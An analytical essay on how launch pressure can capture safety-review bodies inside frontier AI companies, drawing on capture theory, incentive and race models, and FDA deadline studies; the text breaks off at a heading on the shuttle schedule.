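# Regulatory capture inside frontier AI companies: how launch pressure weakens safety review

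## What regulatory capture means and which review bodies in an AI company it can affect

Regulatory capture occurs when a body that should serve the public interest consistently serves those it oversees instead, because of their influence. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain why a government agency can end up protecting the industry it regulates. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published rules for checking a model before release. They have given much of the checking to internal bodies, such as test teams, advisory groups and board committees, while competing to release first. Internal capture is the same process within a company, where a review body comes to serve the product side it should check.

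### One release decision, step by step

A company might finish training a model with strong programming skills and tell its customers to expect it in four weeks. The model first has to pass a safety review, which is the testing, assessment and decision required before training continues, staff use the model or the public gets it. Companies arrange this review differently, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, covers most of the usual steps.

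In the first stage, evaluation, staff test whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sorts hacking ability into three tiers, and a model reaches the middle one if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The tests before release measure proxies for that ability. A low score can help rule out a threshold, but a high score does not establish that the model has crossed it, so the finding rests on what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Most of the testers are employees hired by the company's managers, and their power is to report what they find.

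If the model lands in the middle tier, engineers add safeguards, such as software that detects and blocks attempts at misuse, and the company writes a report on the tests and safeguards. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If the remaining risk is too high, the company's rules require it to hold the model back until further measures reduce the risk. Employees again write the report, and they have more influence than their rank suggests, because most people later in the process will know the model only through what they wrote.

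An internal advisory group then reads the evidence. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to accept the remaining risk. It also approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, according to an extract in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI does not state in its governance framework who appoints the group's members, and refers readers to an appendix of its separate Preparedness Framework for more on how it governs deployment.

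Executives usually make the launch decision, and they are also responsible for revenue. The board appoints the chief executive, who appoints most of the others. The executive who weighs the advisory group's objection may well have promised the launch.

The board sits above the executives, and its directors choose the members of any safety committee. OpenAI presents material changes to its framework to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee risk for European purposes. Companies differ on whether a safety committee can reverse a release.

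Outside assessors can take part in a review at several points. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" outside input, including independent evaluations, attempts to break the safeguards, and expert opinions for the advisory group. The company therefore decides whether to ask and whom. An assessor can publish or withhold an endorsement, if its contract allows, but it cannot hold back the model's release.

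A public authority is the only review body that the company has no part in appointing. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework (their rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards). The European Union's Code of Practice commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers. Officials can act on a breach, but neither text requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

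A review body matters at each of these steps for its corrective function, meaning its ability to change, delay or stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead. Many companies promise this in writing. METR compared twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and found some form of accountability in all twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. It found no conditions for halting deployment in the frameworks from Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA.

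### Capture in the study of government

The modern theory of capture began with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He asked why American oil companies had sought import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the companies. He answered that new refiners would enter the industry to share the cash, whereas control over entry and output keeps the gains with existing firms. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since it was created in 1938.

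Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where more roads were well surfaced, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks. The result is suggestive, but it is only a correlation between interests and rules, and it doesn't show how the railways obtained the limits they wanted.

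Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". An admiring essay in ProMarket lists the words "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses, because Stigler had far too little evidence for such a general claim.

Later scholars often repeated the inference anyway: an industry gained from a rule, so it must have arranged the rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every rule leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They define capture as a result or a process in which regulation, as written or as applied, moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do the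 following:

- State what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry acted, and meant to, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

An industry's motive to capture a regulator does not prove capture, and neither does its benefit from the regulator's decisions. Carpenter and Moss's best illustration is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one interested lawyer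 predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that capture occurred.

Careful checking has overturned at least one textbook case of regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed this to the quiet influence of existing stations. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a re-examination found essentially no evidence of such influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had backed the refusal.

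Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter write *B* for the benefits of a regulation, *K* for its costs, *C* for the loss that capture causes, and η for a cut-off (zero or more) that a policy must clear to be worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if

B − K ≥ η.

Capture is strong if it reverses the verdict, so that

B − K − C < η,

and weak if the regulation still clears the cut-off. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a cut-off of zero, capture stays weak until it destroys more than 6. They think weak capture is common and strong capture rare, and the difference decides the remedy. Reformers should repair a weakly captured regulator, but abolish or replace a strongly captured one.

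The same reasoning applies to an AI company's advisory group. If it misses some dangerous releases under pressure but catches others, it is still worth having. It would do net harm if its approval mainly reassured directors and lawmakers who would otherwise have examined the releases themselves. Olney had a similar use in mind for the Commission.

Stigler worried about rules that keep rivals out of a market. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, or get officials to enforce them weakly, to avoid the cost of complying. They think this has been the more plausible concern in recent decades. It is also the closer model for a safety review weakened by launch pressure.

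### From the agency to the company

Stigler, Carpenter and Moss all write about regulatory capture in government. Applying the concept to a company is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is inexact in places.

An AI company's safety reviewers and product managers work for the same employer and report up to the same chief executive, unlike a factory inspector and a factory manager. Their employer may also want the launch. A legislature that passes a safety law at least officially supports enforcing it, but inside a company there may be nobody above the reviewers who wants their review to constrain a launch.

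Public agencies also have protections that a company's reviewers mostly lack. Moss and Carpenter credit courts, the press and compulsory public comment with preventing the worst capture. A company's advisory group meets in private, and outsiders usually don't learn what it advised unless the company publishes the advice or somebody leaks it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an industry that knows more than its regulator as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all of them. The knowledge gap is smaller for a company's own reviewers, because they can test the unreleased model and question the people who built it, which an official in Sacramento or Brussels mostly can't. I expect these reviewers to fail more often because they lack independence than because they lack knowledge.

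A strict reader of Carpenter and Moss will object that "capture" is only a metaphor when applied inside a company, because their definition requires an industry and public regulation. A company that ignores its own safety staff has not captured them, since they worked for it from the start and managers are supposed to weigh their advice against other considerations. On this view, the accurate terms are "conflict of interest" or "bad management."

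The objection is right about who owns the reviewers, but capture has the same effect in a company as in a public regulator. A body that could have stopped a decision no longer does, while people outside still rely on it. Company review can also be part of public regulation. California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet that requirement. When its Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a risk is acceptable, company employees are therefore applying part of a public rule. For companies under such laws, "capture" is more than a metaphor. The word fits less well where a company never claimed that its reviewers protected anyone but itself.

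The requirement of intent is harder to apply inside a company. Carpenter and Moss use "capture" only for cases in which an industry knowingly pushes for the shift, and they apply that standard even to cultural capture, which works through shared identity, status and relationships. Inside a company, a date that the sales team chose for ordinary commercial reasons can reduce the time for a review even though nobody wanted a worse one. Internal capture therefore requires that the product side's influence caused the shift, but not that anyone intended it. This looser definition makes it easier to over-diagnose capture, a problem Carpenter and Moss complain of, so the evidence about cause has to be better.

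Internal capture can most directly affect the testers, the staff who write the safeguard report and the advisory group, because they all depend on the company for their jobs. A board committee is further from the product, but it sees mostly what executives send it. Outside assessors are not employees, though they may need the company's goodwill to get access again. A public authority can be subject to ordinary regulatory capture. Executives are the people whose influence over these reviewers is in question.

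### Two other uses of the phrase

Most writing about capture and AI concerns the industry's influence over lawmakers and regulators rather than capture inside companies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with policy experts who did not then work for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and academic research in 10. Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, but most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

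Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed. They sorted the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms, found 249 instances in 100 news articles, and called on policymakers to treat the matter as an emergency. Their count shows how varied the reported methods are but, as they acknowledge, does not measure how much capture there is. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, lobbying alone does not count as capture.

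The other use is Stigler's own, in which incumbents seek rules that burden their rivals. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a federal law for the most advanced AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next, and government power to block training or releases among the plan's provisions. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, called the plan regulatory capture, according to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) reported that Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic a year earlier.

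According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objected to a proposed legal threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, so smaller developers would bear costs that richer laboratories can absorb more easily. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks would rather discipline AI through product liability than through an approval regime. Amodei had already answered the general charge in an August post, quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

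A low cut-off could well favour incumbents. But Congress has not passed the plan, so there is no policy change to examine yet, and Sacks has so far shown only a possible motive. The charge is also independent of what happens inside Anthropic. A company could lobby for rules that hurt its rivals while letting its own review weaken, or do neither.

### A test for review bodies

Whether a particular review body inside a company still works as a check matters more than whether the term "regulatory capture" fits it. To judge that, it helps to ask whether the body has ever changed a decision, how much the change delayed the schedule, and whether its finding would have been different if there had been no launch date.

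An advisory group uses its corrective function when it changes the release, for example by getting the launch delayed three weeks or a feature removed. Getting another paragraph added to the safeguard report doesn't count, because the launch goes ahead as before. A record with no changes to any release is a bad sign but not proof of capture, because the models may have been safe, or the engineers may have fixed problems early because they expected a refusal.

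How long a review body can delay a launch shows how much resistance it can overcome. Reviewers who prevail only when their decisions don't affect the schedule haven't yet been tested against launch pressure. But a long delay doesn't prove good judgment, because reviewers can err through wrongful approval, which releases what the company should have held, or wrongful delay, which holds what it could have released.

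The question about the launch date is the hardest to answer and the closest to what Carpenter and Moss demand, because it is about cause. Nobody can run the same review both with and without a launch date, but investigators can compare drafts from before and after the company fixed the date, or compare reviews of similar models under different deadlines. They can also check whether reviewers changed their minds after the model was out and the pressure had gone. If a finding softens in the last week before launch and no new test result explains the change, the date is the most likely reason.

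## Why a reviewer gives way: incentive models of capture and of racing

A launch date can change a finding by changing the reviewer's incentives. Economists have a standard three-person model of how this happens.

### The supervisor in the middle

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; published 1986) describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work. A principal pays for it but cannot see how well the agent did it. A supervisor between them sees more than the principal does and reports to the principal. Tirole's examples include a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter, and the economics profession, a doctoral adviser and a doctoral student.

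In his worked example, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer tests a sample and reports how many failed. The owner sees only that the parts arrived. As long as the worker and the engineer can't make a private deal, the owner can pay the engineer a flat salary. The engineer's pay then doesn't depend on the test results, so the engineer has no reason to lie and the owner can base the worker's pay on the report.

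A private deal between the worker and the engineer ruins this. The worker loses money for every faulty part the engineer reports, so the worker will gladly split with the engineer whatever a lower count saves. An engineer on a flat salary loses nothing by agreeing. Tirole shows that in the extreme case, where the owner observes only delivery, the engineer is useless and the owner would not hire one. He adds that this does not hold in general. If the owner later observes something that depends on the parts' true quality, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to it.

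Tirole's evidence that such coalitions exist was fairly informal. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen at the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, so managers struggled to learn what went on in the workshops.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) applied the idea to regulatory capture, with the firm as the agent, the regulatory agency as the supervisor and Congress as the principal. In their 1988 working paper of the same title, the firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but the agency only sometimes finds out. Congress sees the firm's costs, its output and the agency's report, but not the technology, so an efficient firm can pass for an inefficient one and collect a more generous payment.

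In this model, the agency can reveal the evidence it found or claim that it found none, but it cannot invent evidence. A group therefore gains power over the agency only if it wants evidence hidden, because hiding evidence is the only favour the agency can do for it. Consumers who want efficient regulation have no such power, even when they organise.

In an AI company, the product side is the agent and the safety reviewers are the supervisor. A reviewer can show or withhold evidence, such as a record of the model completing a cyberattack in testing, and withholding it may benefit the product side.

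The side deal is rarely a bribe. Laffont and Tirole thought hopes of a later job with the industry were more common, and they also listed friendship and an industry's willingness not to criticise an agency in public. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains that a job can work better than a secret payment because later regulators can see the firm hiring lenient ones and learn that it rewards leniency. Promotions inside a company are similarly visible.

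*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal made before supervision begins, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. In a safety review, such a deal would be harder to detect than the suppression of a bad result, because a test that was never run leaves no result in the logs.

### What an honest report costs

The model gives an exact condition for honesty. Let *D* be the agent's stake in concealment, meaning the most that the agent would give up to keep a finding from the principal. The agent cannot pass all of *D* to the reviewer, because favours lose value on the way. A bribe can lead to prosecution, a dinner is worth less to the reviewer than its price in cash, and a reviewer who cares about public service dislikes accepting either. Laffont and Tirole put all of this into one number, here called *k*. A favour that is worth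 one dollar to the reviewer costs the agent 1 + *k* dollars. The best offer that the agent can afford is therefore worth

D / (1 + k)

to the reviewer. Let *w* be the extra reward that the principal gives for reporting the finding instead of claiming to have found nothing. The reviewer reports honestly if that reward at least matches the agent's best offer:

w ≥ D / (1 + k).

In an invented example, a company is about to launch a coding model, and a reviewer has found that it can break into well-defended networks. The finding would delay the launch and cost the product side $10 million, so *D* is $10 million. Favours are expensive to deliver, with *k* = 9, so the product side can offer the reviewer something worth at most $1 million. The reviewer must therefore gain at least $1 million in pay, job security or standing by reporting.

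A rival then announces that its own model will launch next week. The same delay would now cost the product side $20 million, and the required reward rises to $2 million. The reviewer's salary and instructions haven't changed, but the reward that secured an honest report last week is now half of what is needed. An incentive scheme that works in quiet months can therefore fail when the company most needs it.

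The size of *k* matters as much as the stake. For an outside regulator *k* is probably high, because bribing an official is a crime. Inside a company it is probably lower, because a product director breaks no law by praising a cooperative reviewer to the chief executive or asking for that reviewer on the next project. If *k* in the example is 1 instead of 9, the reward required for the original stake of $10 million is $5 million.

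Laffont and Tirole recommend reducing how much the firm gains from a hidden finding. In their model, Congress does this by deliberately giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, even though this loses some efficiency. A company could do something similar by paying its product staff bonuses that do not depend on the launch date.

Raising *w* gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate danger, because they earn more when they report it. Laffont and Tirole's model avoids this problem only by assuming that the agency cannot forge evidence. The holistic judgment behind a capability threshold is softer evidence, and a reviewer can slant it in either direction without hiding or inventing any results.

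### When the chief executive prefers the launch

The condition also assumes that the principal wants the truth. Laffont and Tirole concede that their benevolent Congress is "clearly an oversimplification", since interest groups influence its members too. The assumption is even weaker inside a company, because the obvious principal is the chief executive, who may also want the launch.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that launching on time earns the company $40 million. The reviewer's finding implies an expected harm of $100 million, of which the company would bear $15 million through lawsuits and lost customers, and people outside the company would bear $85 million. The company would therefore gain $25 million from a launch that leaves the world as a whole, company included, $60 million worse off.

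A chief executive who decides by the company's accounts will launch with or without the finding, so there is no reason to reward the reviewer for it. The finding could even be a liability, because a written warning may be used in court. The reward *w* is therefore zero or negative. With *w* at zero, the condition for honest reporting holds only if *D* is zero (nobody gains from the reviewer's silence) or *k* is infinite (no favour can buy that silence), so the company is relying entirely on the reviewer's character.

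Tirole's worker had to hide the deal with the engineer from the owner. The product side doesn't need a secret deal, because the chief executive decides on bonuses and promotions and can openly reward a convenient report. The chief executive can also read an honest report and launch anyway.

If the company would bear $50 million of the harm instead of $15 million, the launch would lose it $10 million, and the chief executive would want to know about the finding before the launch. Executives therefore have good commercial reasons to hear about risks that would fall on the company, such as a model that leaks customers' data. Their incentive is weakest where the harm would fall mostly on strangers, or where it would be too large for the company ever to pay for.

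One way to make the incentive model fit is to place the principal higher in the hierarchy. Laffont and Tirole suggest such a reading: the "agency" could stand for a regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for the rest of the legislature. By analogy, the chief executive and the product side together become the agent, and the board or the government becomes the principal. The condition for honest reporting then applies again, but it is harder to meet because *D* is now the whole company's stake in the launch, the agent sets the reviewer's pay, and the principal knows less about the AI model.

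Laffont and Tirole note that if nobody at the top can be trusted to want the truth, it may help to restrict what the decision-makers are allowed to do. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, they argue that such restrictions affect how readily officials side with interest groups (Laffont and Tirole, 1989). A fixed rule against releasing a model above a certain threshold is such a restriction, because it leaves the chief executive less to decide.

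### Two errors with different prices

A reviewer can also give way when nobody has offered a favour, because the reviewer is easier to blame for a wrongful delay than for a wrongful approval. If the reviewer holds a model back, the launch date slips at once, the sales team has to call its customers, and everybody knows who withheld approval. The harm from approving a dangerous model may surface a year later, after several newer models have come out, and possibly nobody will ever trace it to that release.

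Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the release will cause serious harm. Let *H* be the penalty that the reviewer would suffer for having approved it, and *q* the chance that the harm comes to light and somebody connects it with the approval. Let *L* be the penalty for causing a delay. The reviewer pays *L* even when the delay was right, because nobody gets to observe the harm that it prevented. A reviewer who thinks only of these penalties will hold the model back if

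p × q × H > L.

Suppose that *H* is 20 times *L*. If harm always came to light and reached the reviewer, they would hold back any model with more than a 5% chance of causing it. If that happened only one time in five, the cut-off would rise to 25%. The reviewer would then tolerate a risk five times as high, without having taken any favours or changed their estimate of the danger.

The asymmetry is different in some other fields. Critics have long suspected drug regulators of too much caution, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified, while patients who die waiting for a good one usually never learn what would have saved them. In an AI company, the reviewer works alongside the people who suffer from a delay.

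### The race that sets the stake

In the invented example, a rival's launch doubled *D*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this kind of pressure.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

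The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. The price is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

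se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

with *s* never above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both raise it.

If each team knows its own capability only, its safety level is c/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams cut the most corners. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader with a comfortable lead can afford precautions, while one with a rival close behind gives most of them up. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

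| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The other patterns have exceptions. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk for two teams is 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

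Some experimental evidence supports the claim that weaker teams cut more corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to what their opponent had just done. The participants did not have a company's lawyers or customers, so the result is better evidence of how rivalry affects judgment than of how often laboratories skip tests.

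The race model assumes a single winner, a single choice of safety level, and equal enmity between all teams. It treats each team as a single decision-maker that knows exactly how much danger each cut to safety adds. It includes no reviewer, regulator, or hidden information. A company with honest reviewers could therefore still behave as the model predicts, because it would read their reports and accept the risk.

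The model adds an account of the stake to the theory of capture. Hiding a finding gets the product out sooner and so improves the company's chance of winning. At a given level of safety, doubling enmity doubles the value of each percentage point of that chance. It also doubles *D* and the reward that would keep a reviewer honest.

### Regulators, partial prizes and hidden progress

According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI and collective behaviour, existing models of AI development focus largely on winner-takes-all races, although advanced AI may allow several solutions to coexist. Gan (2026) relaxes the winner-takes-all assumption in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, a lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it, and a laboratory that loses still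 keeps a business of some value. In Gan's baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

In Gan's model, a racing laboratory accepts a month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.05 with two laboratories, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. Under a common rule, three laboratories would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.0025. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so their size means little outside that scenario. The effect of extra rivals also depends on Gan's baseline assumption that a fixed total danger is divided among the laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, the part of the pressure that comes from competition peaks at three laboratories and then falls, though total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

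Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, although the laboratories would also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the laboratories kept their old pace, but competition would lead them to speed up, so it would fall only to 66%.

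*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds reviewers to a model of a race between AI companies. The companies must hire private regulators, which the government licenses and pays. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies observe this before they choose how safely to work. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down, so working unsafely no longer reliably brings a company to market first.

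Whether regulators invest depends on how the government pays them. Under what Bova and colleagues call bounty incentives, a regulator is rewarded only for catching unsafe companies. Companies that face a capable regulator learn to act safely, so the regulator catches no one and cannot recover the cost of its methods. The reward *w* for reporting a finding has the same weakness if reviewers must put in substantial effort before they can find anything. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed something it should have caught. This penalizes wrongful approval only if the government can discover the misses, which requires strong monitoring of its own. Rewards that are too generous can also slow companies down where the risks are small.

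Later work also complicates the finding that information makes races more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that decide at every moment whether to stop, and a firm that stops may induce its rival to stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race on until disaster is certain. Faster news generally helps, but when the firms trust each other only moderately, some increases in speed can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

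In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer they can do so, the harder it is to sustain mutual restraint, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The two lines of work consider different kinds of knowledge. Knowing a rival's strength before making a single choice is dangerous, but a firm that can still respond benefits from knowing what its rival is doing. Hidden progress also matters to the reviewer, because managers have to guess how close a rival is. A false rumour of a rival's launch raises *D* as much as a true one if the product side believes it.

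## How a fixed launch date shortens safety testing

When a company sets a launch date before its engineers have finished the model, safety testing gets only the time left after the earlier work, which can be very little. If a test is skipped for lack of time, reviewers have no result from it to report, soften or hide.

Suppose managers schedule a launch ten weeks ahead. They allow five weeks to finish training, four for safety tests and one to write up the results and decide whether to launch. Training then overruns by three weeks. Unless the launch moves back too, the testers get one week instead of four, although nobody judged that one week was enough. If a tester finds a problem on the fifth day, the engineers have two days to fix it before the write-up starts, and anyone who wants longer has to ask openly for a delay.

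### What one week of testing can find

Some dangerous abilities show up on the first afternoon. Others appear only after testers have learned how to prompt the model well or have connected it to the right tools. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much the length of the test then matters. Let *m* be the average number of weeks that testers need to find a particular ability, and *t* the number of weeks they have. If they are equally likely to find it in any week, however long they have already searched, their chance of finding it in time is

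1 − e^(−t/m).

The table gives this chance in three cases. In the first, an ability takes eight weeks to find on average. In the second, automated tests cut the average for the same ability to one week. In the third, testers can find an ability only in two stages that average four weeks each, for example because they must work out how to get the model to use a tool before they can discover what it can do with it.

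| Average time to find the ability | 1 week of testing | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| 8 weeks, in two stages of 4 | 3% | 26% | 99% |
| 1 week | 63% | 98% | almost 100% |

In the ten-week schedule above, keeping the launch date would cut the chance of finding the ability that takes eight weeks to find on average from 39% to 12%. The chance falls by a larger proportion when testers must make one discovery before they can make another, because one week of testing is seldom long enough for both.

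A short test that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose reviewers initially put the chance that a model has the eight-week ability at 10%. After one week without a finding, they should still put it at 8.9%. After 26 weeks without a finding, they should put it at 0.4%. Yet testers could truthfully report in both cases that they found no such ability. A reviewer who would approve the model only if the chance were 5% or lower would need about six weeks of clean results, and therefore the power to delay the launch.

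### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Nobody keeps a record of the dangerous abilities that AI testers have missed. There is a rough record of drug regulators' mistakes, because an unsafe drug eventually gets a new warning or leaves the market. Researchers can therefore check whether drug reviewers make worse decisions under a deadline.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide on 90% of applications within a set time. The limit for standard drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997, and six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008, the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency was spending each year on new drug reviews.

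Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote the definition of capture with David Moss, studied these deadlines with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In their first figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

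The FDA pointed out errors in the study, and Janet Woodcock, a senior official there, denied that the deadlines affected safety. In a letter that July, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that the study had left out "four or five of the black box warnings" but replied that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. He also put his raw data online. His corrected figures, for 1993 to 2005, were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

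The correction shrank the gap from almost fivefold to threefold. The new percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings can change the ratio substantially. The dispute did not change the direction of the result, but its exact size is uncertain.

A longer follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), supports this. It first uses 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to show that the deadlines changed when the FDA decided. Once priority drugs had a six-month limit, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the limit, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

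They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs from the deadline era. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. They also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular doses or forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could easily have been chance.

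Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them may be approved near the deadline, and they might have caused more problems anyway. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treats, its novelty and its priority status. They also compared the late approvals with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and the late approvals still had more problems. Difficulty is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, although a study without random assignment cannot rule it out.

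Their data on advisory committees suggest that a deadline does the most damage at the end of a review, when officials should be discussing the remaining risks and deciding how to warn doctors about them. They also point out that the punishment for lateness is certain, quick and easy to measure, while the harm a bad approval does to an agency's reputation is uncertain and slow. A safety reviewer at an AI company who weighs a delay against a later harm faces the same imbalance. This does not prove that the FDA should have had no deadlines, because patients benefit when a good drug arrives sooner.

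Deadlines can matter even without a legal penalty behind them, as is usually the case for launch dates at AI companies. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more harmful effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which regulators hurry to meet their own internal targets.

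### The shuttle schedule before the loss of Columbia

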